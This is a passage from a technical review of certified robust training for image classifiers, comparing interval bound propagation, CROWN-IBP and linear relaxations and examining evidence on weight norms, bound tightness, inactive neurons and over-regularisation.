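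Scaling the whole network leaves the certificate unchanged, but shrinking the weights while the biases stay fixed can tighten the bound. Suppose the second neuron in the example has a bias of 0.05. Its input then ranges from −0.05 to 0.35, so it is unstable. Halving its two weights changes the range to 0 to 0.2, where the ReLU is linear and the relaxation is exact. The neuron is now easier to bound, but it no longer does anything non-linear around this image. In the later version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues offer a less specific form of this idea, suggesting that the complicated relaxation is hard to optimise and that the optimiser tightens it "naively" by reducing the norms. Counting the unstable neurons during training would test this mechanism, but their plot shows only the verified error and the norm.

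### The CROWN-IBP experiment

The lines in a linear relaxation depend on the range [l, u] of every neuron, so these ranges must be computed first. Wong and colleagues' method and ordinary CROWN find them by treating each layer in turn as the output and working backwards from it, so the computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP gets the ranges from one forward pass of IBP and works backwards only once, from the class margins. Zhang and colleagues report that training one five-layer digit classifier took about an hour with CROWN-IBP and about 45 hours with Wong and colleagues' method.

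CROWN-IBP trains on a mixture of two guaranteed margins, one from IBP and one from the backward pass:

$$(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two lower bounds is still a lower bound, so the robust loss keeps its guarantee. In most of the experiments, β starts at 1 and falls to 0 while ε rises. The linear relaxation therefore stabilizes early training, when IBP bounds are loosest, and the network finishes training on IBP alone. The June 2019 version did not include the ordinary loss on clean images, so that loss cannot be the reason the norm grew in that version.

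The norm plot comes from a small four-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ induced norm of its second convolutional layer and trained it until epoch 100, which was 40 epochs after ε reached 0.3. The final verified error was 0.11 under CROWN-IBP, where the norm kept growing, and 0.50 under Wong and colleagues' method, where it dipped.

β had reached 0 by epoch 60, so the comparison over the last 40 epochs is between a linear relaxation and plain IBP. CROWN-IBP's own relaxation therefore cannot explain the growing norm, at least over those epochs.

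The later version of the paper describes this result more cautiously than the earlier one. In June 2019, Zhang and colleagues placed the turning point at roughly ε = 0.15, in epoch 30, and stated as a finding that the method forces the model to learn small weights, which severely reduces its "representation power". They attributed this to the linearity of the bound and credited IBP's success to its non-linearity. In the later version, they moved the turning point to roughly ε = 0.2, in epoch 40, described the decrease as slight, and presented the lack of capacity as a possibility and over-regularisation as a conjecture. They also dropped the argument from row norms to layer norms and moved the comparison between IBP and an ordinary non-linear network to an appendix, where they present it as a conjecture too.

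The later version does not explain why the turning point changed. The curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a new run or a different reading of the same curve could account for the change. Either way, the timing is too uncertain to tell whether the norm fell before the error rose.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the 39-point gap in verified error. Zhang and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks five times each with CROWN-IBP, and at ε = 0.3 no network's verified error had a standard deviation above 0.6 points. They published no repeated measurements of the norm, or of either curve under Wong and colleagues' method.

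### What the plot can show about capacity

The plot covers one layer of one network under two training methods, and the researchers measured the norm but did not control it. The high robust error may have caused the small norm, since high robust error can shrink the weights, as the previous section showed. Raising the norm would not have fixed the network either, because rescaling adjacent layers could bring the norm up to its CROWN-IBP value and leave the verified error at 0.50.

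The error on clean images is better evidence that the network underfits. Zhang and colleagues list a published result from Wong and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with a clean error of 14.87% and a verified error of 43.1%. Small convolutional networks can classify these digits almost perfectly, and CROWN-IBP's best network at this radius had a clean error of only 1.82%. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP at ε = 16/255 had lower clean and verified errors than Wong and colleagues had at half that radius. Something about Wong and colleagues' training kept their networks from fitting the task, but the clean errors do not show that small weights were the cause.

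Better tuning removes part of the deficit. Jovanović and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST with DeepZ, a relaxation equivalent to that of Wong and colleagues. After they tuned the schedule, learning rate and weight penalty, the network had a clean error of 7.5% and a verified error of 30.2% at ε = 0.3. The architectures differ, so the comparison with the earlier 43.1% and 50% is rough, but the same bound allowed a much better result than the one in the norm plot.

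Their results under attack also show that verified error is a poor measure of capacity. The DeepZ network classified 87.0% of the images correctly under PGD, and the same architecture trained with IBP classified 89.7%. The certified accuracies were 69.8% and 86.8%, so the gap was 17 points when certified but less than 3 points under attack. The true difference in robustness may be larger than 3 points, but much of the DeepZ network's verified error may come from the bound. For example, certifying the same weights with CROWN raises the network's certified accuracy to 74.0%. Verified error can therefore rise with ε because the bound gets looser, rather than because the network lacks capacity.

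On MNIST, the damage from training with linear relaxations depends heavily on the perturbation radius. If the relaxations wasted capacity through small weights, the damage should appear whenever capacity matters. The table gives the certified accuracies, in per cent, that Jovanović and colleagues obtained with a five-layer fully connected network and the three-layer convolutional network.

| Network | ε | IBP | DeepZ |
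|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| Fully connected | 0.2 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Fully connected | 0.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
| Convolutional | 0.2 | 91.3 | 88.8 |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 86.8 | 69.8 |

DeepZ is ahead at the smallest radius in both networks and far behind at the largest. This partly fits the conjecture of Zhang and colleagues, who expected over-regularisation especially at larger ε. They also saw a benefit from regularisation at small ε, where IBP-based training overfits. One of their CROWN-IBP networks had a verified error of 0.01% on the training images at ε = 0.1 but 5.63% on the test images. Adding an ℓ1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights, raised the training error to 0.98% and lowered the test error to 3.60%, slightly below the best published result of Wong and colleagues, 3.67%.

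This experiment does intervene on the weights, but only at small radii. At ε = 0.2 the same penalty reduced the test error from 6.06% to 5.48%, a much smaller gain. The paper reports no result at ε = 0.3, where the conjecture predicts that the penalty would do harm. Early stopping worked about as well as the penalty. In the June 2019 version, Zhang and colleagues report verified errors of 3.55% at ε = 0.1 and 4.98% at ε = 0.2 with a shorter schedule. At these radii, then, some of the freedom that IBP-based training gives the weights goes into fitting peculiarities of the training set.

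CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is a harder case for the conjecture, because the images are difficult enough for underfitting to be a concern. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1, so the network trained on the relaxation bound to the end. Their largest network reached a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% to 58.48% for IBP with the same architecture and 46.11% for Wong and colleagues. Training with the kind of bound they suspected of over-regularising therefore gave an error about nine points lower than their best IBP run.

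The two versions of the paper are close to a controlled comparison. In the June 2019 version, CROWN-IBP switched to pure IBP by the end of training at this radius too. The later version keeps the relaxation and repeats the experiment on the same collection of smaller architectures, with identical numbers for the IBP baseline. Among the eight larger networks in this collection, the median verified error fell from 53.90% to 50.83%. Part of this improvement could come from the change in verification, from IBP to the CROWN-IBP bound. But the clean error of the median network, which doesn't depend on the verifier, also fell, from 40.07% to 34.20%, so dropping the relaxation at the end of training had made the networks fit worse.

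CROWN-IBP takes the ranges of the hidden neurons from IBP, so its relaxation differs from Wong and colleagues'. But their result of 46.11% shows that the fully linear method also does well here. If linear relaxations over-regularise, they do so only when the radius is large enough to make the relaxation loose.

### Tight bounds that are hard to train on

Jovanović and colleagues list over-regularisation among existing hypotheses for why training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, and note that its proponents had not investigated it further. Their own explanation is that a tight bound may permit an excellent network that gradient descent cannot find, because the loss jumps or curves sharply as the weights change.

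The argument begins with a theorem about the best certified accuracy a relaxation permits, which training may not reach. Suppose one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, so that it certifies every image the looser one certifies, whatever the weights. Then the best certified accuracy available with the tighter relaxation is at least as high, because the best weights for the looser relaxation do at least as well when certified with the tighter one.

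hBox is such a relaxation. It treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but tracks exact dependencies through all other neurons. On the convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 86.8%, so hBox can certify at least as many images with those weights. Training with hBox reached only 83.7%. The missing three points cannot come from a limit on what the architecture can represent under the hBox bound. Halving the learning rate brought hBox to 85.9%, which also suggests that the optimiser was at fault.

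The theorem does not settle the case of Wong and colleagues, because their relaxation is not strictly tighter than IBP. When Jovanović and colleagues tried to certify the IBP-trained network with linear relaxations, neither DeepZ nor CROWN certified more than 46.7% of the images. The IBP-trained weights therefore perform poorly under a linear relaxation, and the weights that perform best under one may really be worse. The method in the norm plot may therefore still over-regularise.

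Two properties of the loss could mislead gradient descent. The first is discontinuity, which occurs in CROWN because it switches between two lower lines. Consider the output y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and weight w. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the flat lower line and correctly finds that y is at least 1. Once w exceeds 0, CROWN switches to the sloping line and the bound drops to just above 0, even though the true minimum is still 1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop, so a small step in the weights can cause a large, unexpected change in the loss.

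The second property is sensitivity. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and ask what kind of function of δ the output bounds are. Under IBP and hBox they are piecewise linear. Under DeepZ and CROWN they are ratios of polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) itself depends on the weights, and each layer multiplies such ratios together. With M neurons in every layer and B blocks of ReLU and linear layers after the first such block, the degree can reach

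$$2\cdot 3^{B}\,M^{B+1}$$

For three weight layers of 100 neurons, B is 1 and the limit is 60,000. Actual networks may be far below this limit, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The next table compares the relaxations on the convolutional MNIST network. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for an ordinarily trained network, so a higher value means a tighter bound. The last column is the certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 after training with each relaxation. In the CROWN-IBP row, β stays at 1 throughout.

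| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2 |

IBP is the only continuous relaxation with low sensitivity, and it gives the best result despite being the loosest. The order of the others is harder to explain. CROWN-IBP is both discontinuous and highly sensitive, yet it beats DeepZ, which has only one of these defects. Jovanović and colleagues suggest that the degree of sensitivity matters, as well as whether it is high or low, since CROWN-IBP's limit grows more slowly than DeepZ's. But with only five relaxations and three properties, many explanations would fit the table. Most of the results also come from single runs, while IBP's is the best of ten seeds, which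 averaged 86.1%.

Their most direct test varies the continuity of a bound. They widened every IBP range by a fixed amount ω on each side, which leaves the loss continuous. A second version widens the ranges by less, but by amounts that jump as the weights change. It is strictly tighter, so without optimisation problems it should do at least as well. With ω = 1 and few jumps, its certified accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.8% compared with 80.0%. With very frequent jumps, its accuracy fell to 57.0% at ω = 1 and to a trivial 11.3% at ω = 1.5, where the continuous version still reached 77.3%. Discontinuity can therefore ruin training even when the bound gets tighter. But moderately frequent jumps did little harm at ω = 1, and the experiment does not establish how much of the trouble with real relaxations comes from discontinuity. Discontinuity also cannot explain the trouble with DeepZ, whose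 loss is continuous.

Jovanović and colleagues did not measure weight norms, but their tuned settings give some indirect evidence. If a relaxation already kept the weights too small, training with it should require little or no extra weight penalty. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.3, CROWN did best without an ℓ1 penalty, as we would expect if it over-regularised. DeepZ, the equivalent of the method in the norm plot, did best with a penalty ten times as strong as IBP's. They tuned several settings together, and in the fully connected network DeepZ did best with a weaker penalty, so these choices are weak evidence in either direction.

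A more convincing test would keep the bound and change only the optimisation. This is what Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, did. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random weights nearby:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'\sim\mathcal{N}(\theta,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

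Averaging the loss over random noise turns its jumps into slopes, and the smoothed loss is provably continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original loss does not grow too quickly. On a small convolutional network, noise with σ = 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in the loss computed with DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. Noise with σ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed the bad minimum, but σ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

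The average takes too much computation to calculate exactly, so they estimated its gradient in two ways. PGPE samples random weights and uses only the loss values, whereas RGS uses the gradients at the sampled weights and is up to 40 times faster. The table shows the certified accuracies, in per cent, from their main illustration.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
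| IBP | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| DeepPoly | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

The loosest bound gives the best results with ordinary gradients, but the tightest does once smoothing is used. Balauca and colleagues did not change the relaxations, so a fixed limit on capacity cannot explain why DeepPoly improved. Its earlier deficit must have come at least partly from optimisation. However, that deficit was only 1.2 points, while the gap in the norm plot is 39. To attribute most of that gap to the optimiser, one would need to show that smoothing makes a linear relaxation work well at a radius where it otherwise fails badly.

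The two explanations are compatible. If the optimiser shrinks the weights naively, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, the small norm results from a difficult optimisation problem, and the architecture could do better with the same bound. Repeating the norm plot with a smoothed loss would help to test this, provided the comparison accounted for the weight growth that lower robust error produces by itself.

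Balauca and colleagues direct the charge of over-regularisation at IBP-based methods instead, writing that these regularise severely and limit a network's "effective capacity", which lowers its accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues report clean errors that support this at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with no ordinary loss in the objective, their largest network misclassified 38.54% of clean images after IBP training and 28.48% after training on the relaxation bound.

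## How interval bound training shapes the weights

Balauca and colleagues argue that IBP-based training limits effective capacity. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing weights are a sign of capacity, because the norm in Zhang and colleagues' plot kept growing after training switched to interval bounds. But IBP training also changes the signs of the weights and switches neurons off, and a norm may not reflect either change.

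### Centres, radii and growing weights

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, made IBP practical for training large networks. They describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width. An affine layer, with weights W and biases b, turns these into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

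where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre passes through the layer as an ordinary input would, while the radius depends only on the sizes of the weights. The ReLU is then applied to the two ends of the interval, μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

Larger absolute weights widen the interval, so one might expect IBP training to keep the weights small. But the loss depends on the lower end of the margin's interval, and the width matters only through its effect on that end. Suppose that the margin gives weight $w_j$ to the jth neuron of the last hidden layer, whose output lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The guaranteed margin is

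$$m = b + \sum_{w_j>0} w_j\,l_j \;-\; \sum_{w_j<0} |w_j|\,u_j$$

ReLU outputs are never negative, so increasing a positive weight in this sum never lowers m, and it raises m whenever the neuron is certain to be active. In the example from the previous section, the margin was h₁ − 2h₂, with h₁ between 1.8 and 2.6 and h₂ between 0 and 0.3, so IBP bounds it between 1.2 and 2.6. Doubling the weight on h₁ changes these bounds to 3.0 and 5.2. The interval widens from 1.4 to 2.2, but the guaranteed margin rises from 1.2 to 3.0.

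Some large weights in the last layer have no effect on the margin. Gowal and colleagues subtract the weights of the two classes before taking absolute values, so any weight that the classes share cancels. If a neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and its weight is 5 for both classes, it contributes nothing to the margin, whereas bounding the two scores separately would lower the guaranteed margin by 5. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the subtraction reduced a small network's median verified error from 25.67% to 24.94%, but a large network's only from 16.39% to 16.33%. They took the smaller gain as a sign that larger networks adapt to the bound in other ways.

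The formula also shows that large weights do harm when they are negative and apply to neurons with a high upper bound. In earlier layers, the harm comes from paths that cancel in the true output but add up in the interval. Training can avoid this harm without shrinking the weights, either by aligning their signs so that little cancels or by making neurons inactive so that their intervals collapse to zero.

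### Signs that make the bound exact

The effect of signs is easiest to see in a network of two linear layers without ReLUs. The smallest box that contains all the true outputs has radius |W₂W₁|r, whereas the IBP box has radius |W₂||W₁|r. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, call the ratio of the two the propagation tightness:

$$\tau = \frac{|W_2W_1|\,r}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,r}$$

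Each output has its own tightness ratio. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a tightness of 0.01 means the IBP interval is a hundred times too wide.

The table compares three choices for the first layer. In all three, W₂ = (1, 1), so the output is the sum of two hidden neurons, and both inputs have the same radius.

| Rows of W₁ | W₂W₁ | Frobenius | ℓ∞ induced | Spectral | Rank of W₁ | Tightness |
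|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the first matrix, the second input cancels, so the true radius is 2r, but IBP returns 4r. Changing one sign gives the second matrix, for which IBP is exact. The two hidden neurons now compute the same thing, so the rank of the layer's weight matrix falls from two to one. The Frobenius and ℓ∞ induced norms stay the same because they depend only on the absolute values of the entries, but the spectral norm increases.

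With ReLUs, the first matrix gives the small network that Jovanović and colleagues used to compare relaxations. The IBP range for that network was twice as wide as the true one. The second matrix gives 2ReLU(x₁ + x₂), for which IBP is exact, but this function bends along only one line in the input space, while the first bends along two.

Exact bounds do not always reduce the rank, as the third matrix shows. Mao and colleagues proved exactly when two linear layers have a tightness of 1 for every input box. For each input and each output, the products of weights along all the paths between them must have the same sign, with zeros allowed. Non-negative weights meet this condition, but so do many matrices with mixed signs.

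The condition is still restrictive when no weights are zero. Of the four entries where any two rows of W₂W₁ meet any two columns, an even number must then be negative, so three of the signs determine the fourth. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column therefore determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely (19 of 100 when d = 10). Multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change these signs, so a network can meet the condition at any weight norm.

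Zero weights relax the condition because a path that contains one cannot conflict with any other. In the third matrix, each hidden neuron receives only one input, so the second layer's signs can be anything. This suggests that IBP training may favour sparse layers. Gowal and colleagues displayed the first convolutional layer of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found extremely sparse filters. They inferred that IBP "strongly limits the capacity of the underlying network".

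The observed sparsity is weak evidence about interval bounds in particular, since it was judged by eye and in only one layer. On MNIST, the filters from Wong and colleagues' method looked even sparser, and adversarial training, which uses no bounds, also produced sparse filters on CIFAR-10. Sparsity also wouldn't necessarily show up in a norm, because a row with one weight of 9 has the same absolute sum as a row with nine weights of 1.

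### How tight trained networks become

To test whether their networks had adapted to IBP, Gowal and colleagues verified the same weights with IBP and with an exact solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. The solver had ten minutes per image, and an image counted as an error if a further, relaxed attempt also failed to resolve it, so the true figure may be slightly lower. IBP therefore missed very few of the images that the solver could certify. The adaptation is specific to intervals, since linear relaxations certify IBP-trained networks poorly.

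The adaptation is less complete at small radii. On CIFAR-10, the two verified errors were 68.44% and 67.96% at ε = 8/255, but 55.88% and 49.98% at ε = 2/255. The MNIST comparison also somewhat favours IBP, because the network was trained at ε = 0.4, which is larger than the test radius.

Intervals can be far from exact even when the error rates are similar, because a wide interval can still certify an image with a large margin. The propagation tightness measures the intervals directly, but it requires the smallest box, which takes too much computation to find for a ReLU network of realistic size. Mao and colleagues therefore fix each ReLU in its on or off state at a given image, which makes the network linear near that image, and compute the tightness of the linear network. On a small MNIST network, this local tightness was within about 0.5% of the exact value for radii up to the training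 radius of 0.05, and within 2.2% at 0.1.

They then compared five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. PGD is ordinary adversarial training. COLT combines adversarial and certified training without IBP bounds, and IBP-R adds IBP bounds to adversarial training as a weak penalty. SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the permitted one, and an attack chooses where to place that small box. The accuracies are percentages, and those for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

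| Method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
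| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

In the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the IBP box is about a thousand times as wide as the true one. In the IBP-trained network, it is about 25% too wide at 2/255 and about 2% too wide at 8/255. At both radii, clean accuracy falls as the boxes get tighter. Certified accuracy varies less regularly with tightness. At 2/255, it is about eleven percentage points lower for the network trained with IBP than for the one trained with IBP-R, while at 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

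These methods differ in more than tightness, so the table alone cannot show that tightness lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues also varied just one setting within SABR, the size of the small box relative to the permitted one. As they reduced it on a seven-layer network at 2/255, tightness fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until tightness dropped below 0.5. The box size affects the loss in several ways, so this experiment doesn't isolate tightness either. But it does show that an IBP-trained network is tighter than necessary at this radius, and that reducing the pressure toward tightness lets the same architecture fit better.

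The training radius matters because it sets the size of the boxes. When a three-layer CIFAR-10 network was trained with IBP or SABR, tightness rose with the radius, reaching 0.98, but it barely changed with PGD training. In SABR, tightness depended mainly on the size of the box that IBP propagated, and much less on the radius the network was meant to withstand.

There is also a theoretical argument that IBP training should increase tightness. Mao and colleagues proved that, in deep linear networks, a small step that increases tightness does not increase the difference between the IBP loss and the clean loss, which is the part of the loss that comes from the interval alone. They assumed, among other things, that all outputs have the same tightness and that changing the weights alters the product of their absolute values proportionally much more than it alters the true product. Real networks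 may not satisfy these conditions, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

None of these comparisons includes the norm of a layer's weights. Tightness does not depend on scale, so two networks can have the same tightness even if their weight norms differ by a factor of 100. The table therefore doesn't show whether the IBP-trained networks have larger or smaller weights than the others.

### Width, depth and usable capacity

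If IBP training limits how much of a network is usable, adding neurons should help. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and clean accuracy from 85.70% to 90.31%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. So the narrow networks were too small for MNIST under IBP training, even though the data set is easy with ordinary training.

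The gains were much smaller in the seven-layer convolutional network, which was already wide. Doubling its width on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. At 8/255, SABR gained 0.83 points but IBP lost 0.19, the only decline in the comparisons.

Width helps partly because a narrow layer can preserve every data point and still enlarge the boxes around them. Suppose the data vary in only k independent directions of a much larger input space. A linear layer with k neurons can encode every data point without loss, and the next layer can reconstruct it. But if those directions are random, IBP makes the reconstructed box wider than the original by a factor of about 2k/π, and even the smallest box containing every possible output grows in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the factors are about 64 and 8. A layer as wide as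 the input can copy each value, which leaves the box unchanged.

Extra depth was less useful. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which shows how well a network fits rather than how well it generalises. The share peaked at seven layers and then dropped, although a deeper network can represent more functions. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which Mao and colleagues read as a sign of stronger regularisation in the deeper networks. The certified share could also have dropped because deeper networks are harder to optimise, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

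### The size of the starting weights

Before training, IBP bounds are very loose. Mao and colleagues measured tightness as the width of the exact interval divided by the width of the IBP interval. For two linear layers with random, normally distributed weights and d neurons between them, they showed that this ratio is close to $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$. With 500 neurons it is about 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. The upper limit they derived for deeper networks falls exponentially with depth, and with six linear layers of this width it is below 0.0002. The formula doesn't depend on the variance of the weights, so starting with smaller weights would not improve the ratio.

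Smaller starting weights do help with another problem, the absolute width of the intervals. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how much an untrained layer widens the average interval. If each neuron receives n inputs, the factor is

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|w|$$

where E|w| is the average absolute weight. The factor of one half appears because a ReLU cuts the average interval in half. With Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose random starting weights, the result is √n/4. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron, which gives a factor of about 45. Several such factors multiply through the network, so the first robust losses are enormous.

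Shi and colleagues set the factor to 1 with what they call IBP initialisation, which draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$. The absolute weights in a row then sum to 2 on average, whatever the layer's width. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, Xavier initialisation gives an average sum of about 90. The ℓ∞ induced norm is somewhat higher than the average in both cases. Two networks can therefore start training with norms that differ by a factor of about 45 in one layer, so differences between their final norms are hard to interpret unless both used the same initialisation.

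Earlier IBP training dealt with the wide intervals by slowly raising the radius ε from 0. Gowal and colleagues found that without this schedule, their MNIST networks at ε = 0.4 never exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Shi and colleagues wanted a shorter schedule, so they also added a penalty for layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's. They warn that a network without full batch normalisation could satisfy this penalty trivially by making its outputs small. A small norm would then result from the penalty and be weak evidence of which functions the network could have learned.

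### Neurons that training switches off

The simplest way to remove a neuron's output interval is to make the neuron inactive. If the upper end of its input interval is zero or less, its output is zero for every input in the box, so it adds nothing to later intervals, however large its outgoing weights are.

The IBP rule tends to push down the upper bounds of unstable neurons. Suppose a neuron is unstable on some image, so its output interval runs from 0 to u. The lower end stays at 0 if the lower end of the neuron's input interval moves slightly. Widening an interval inside the network can never narrow the final intervals, so raising u can never raise a guaranteed margin. The gradient of the IBP loss on this image therefore pushes u down or leaves it unchanged. Only other images or an ordinary loss on clean images can push u up.

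A neuron's output interval can shrink to zero width while its weights grow. For example, a ReLU neuron with two inputs, each between 0.5 and 0.7, and weights of 1 and −1 has a pre-activation between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output lies between 0 and 0.2. If the second weight becomes −2, the pre-activation lies between −0.9 and −0.3, and the output is always 0. The sum of the weights' absolute values has risen from 2 to 3, and the width of the pre-activation interval has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

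If a neuron is inactive on every training image, its incoming weights receive no further gradient. They stay about the same size unless weight decay shrinks them, and they still count toward every norm of the weight matrix. The neuron's row could even have the largest absolute sum, which would then be the layer's ℓ∞ induced norm even though the neuron contributes nothing to the network's output on those images.

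Shi and colleagues observed this bias in a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where IBP training left many more neurons inactive than active or unstable, especially when the radius rose quickly. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that most neurons die during both IBP and CROWN-IBP training. They suspect this restricts what the network can represent.

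Both papers define "dead" and "inactive" by a neuron's interval on a given input. A neuron that is off for most images may still be useful if, for example, it responds to a few kinds of animal. It is wasted only if it is off for nearly all images, so a large share of inactive neurons on each image does not by itself prove that capacity is lost.

Better evidence comes from changing the balance between active and inactive neurons and observing the errors. Shi and colleagues did this partly with batch normalisation, which centres the intervals near zero so that fewer neurons have entirely negative intervals. They also added a penalty while ε is rising, which increases the loss when active and inactive neurons contribute too unequally to the mean and variance of each layer's interval centres.

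On CIFAR-10, the seven-layer network had a verified error of 69.43% at 8/255 and a clean error of 57.08% after 160 epochs of IBP training. With batch normalisation in every layer, these fell to 67.01% and 53.80%. Adding IBP initialisation and the penalty on interval width lowered them to 66.74% and 53.08%, and adding the balance penalty lowered them further to 65.58% and 51.72%. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the last improvement is several times the standard deviation.

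Clean error fell along with verified error, so the networks fitted the task better, as one would expect if inactive neurons had been limiting them. But batch normalisation also makes optimisation easier in general, which could also explain the improvement. The balance penalty tests the inactive-neuron explanation more specifically, and its effect nearly disappeared in a shorter, 70-epoch schedule, where verified error fell only from 68.96% to 68.81%. If anything, the penalty should have helped more in that schedule, because the imbalance is worse when the radius rises quickly.

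Lyu and colleagues changed the activation function instead. Their parameterised ramp function, ParamRamp, levels off at both the top and the bottom, so a neuron can have a narrow output interval without being stuck near zero. The table gives the percentage error rates that Shi and colleagues list for networks with and without ParamRamp.

| Training | Data and ε | Verified, ReLU | Verified, ParamRamp | Clean, ReLU | Clean, ParamRamp |
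|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01 | 10.88 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| CROWN-IBP | MNIST, 0.4 | 12.06 | 10.61 | 2.17 | 2.36 |
| IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44 | 67.09 | 50.51 | 55.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66.94 | 65.08 | 54.02 | 51.94 |

Verified error fell in all four comparisons, but clean error fell in only one. If ReLU networks misclassified images because too many of their neurons were dead, clean error should have improved more consistently. Part of the gain in verified error may come from the verifier, because Lyu and colleagues certified their networks with a tighter linear bound, while the ReLU results use IBP. The two IBP rows are less reliable because the ReLU network on MNIST was trained for half as many epochs and the one on CIFAR-10 had additional adversarial training.

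Shi and colleagues kept the ReLU and reached almost the same verified errors, 10.82% on MNIST and 65.03% on CIFAR-10 in their best runs. In both approaches, the clean error on CIFAR-10 stayed above 51%, compared with about 31% for Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same radius. The architectures differ, but a 20-point gap suggests that inactive neurons account for only a small part of the accuracy lost to IBP training.

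## Layer norms in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training does not compute bounds, so its loss does not directly reward narrow intervals. Many researchers have still expected robust networks to have small weights, because small weights limit how much a perturbation can grow from layer to layer. Liang and Huang (2020) tested this expectation in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* by comparing the layer norms of networks with and without adversarial training, and by penalising the norms of ordinary networks to see whether robustness improved.

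### Norms with and without adversarial training

The comparison needed exact norms for convolutions. Besides the ℓ∞ induced norm, Liang and Huang used the ℓ1 induced norm, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column of the layer's matrix. This norm equals the largest possible total change in the outputs when one input value changes by one unit.

The ℓ1 induced norm of a convolution depends on its stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions. Take the kernel (1, −2, 1) on a strip of five pixels. With a stride of 1, all three weights are applied to the middle pixel, so its column in the convolution's matrix has an absolute sum of 4. With a stride of 2, only the outer weights or the middle weight can apply to a given pixel, and no column's absolute sum exceeds 2. The ℓ∞ induced norm is 4 with either stride. Their formulas account for stride and for padding at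 the image's edges, and can be computed up to 14,000 times faster than exact spectral norms could be with earlier methods.

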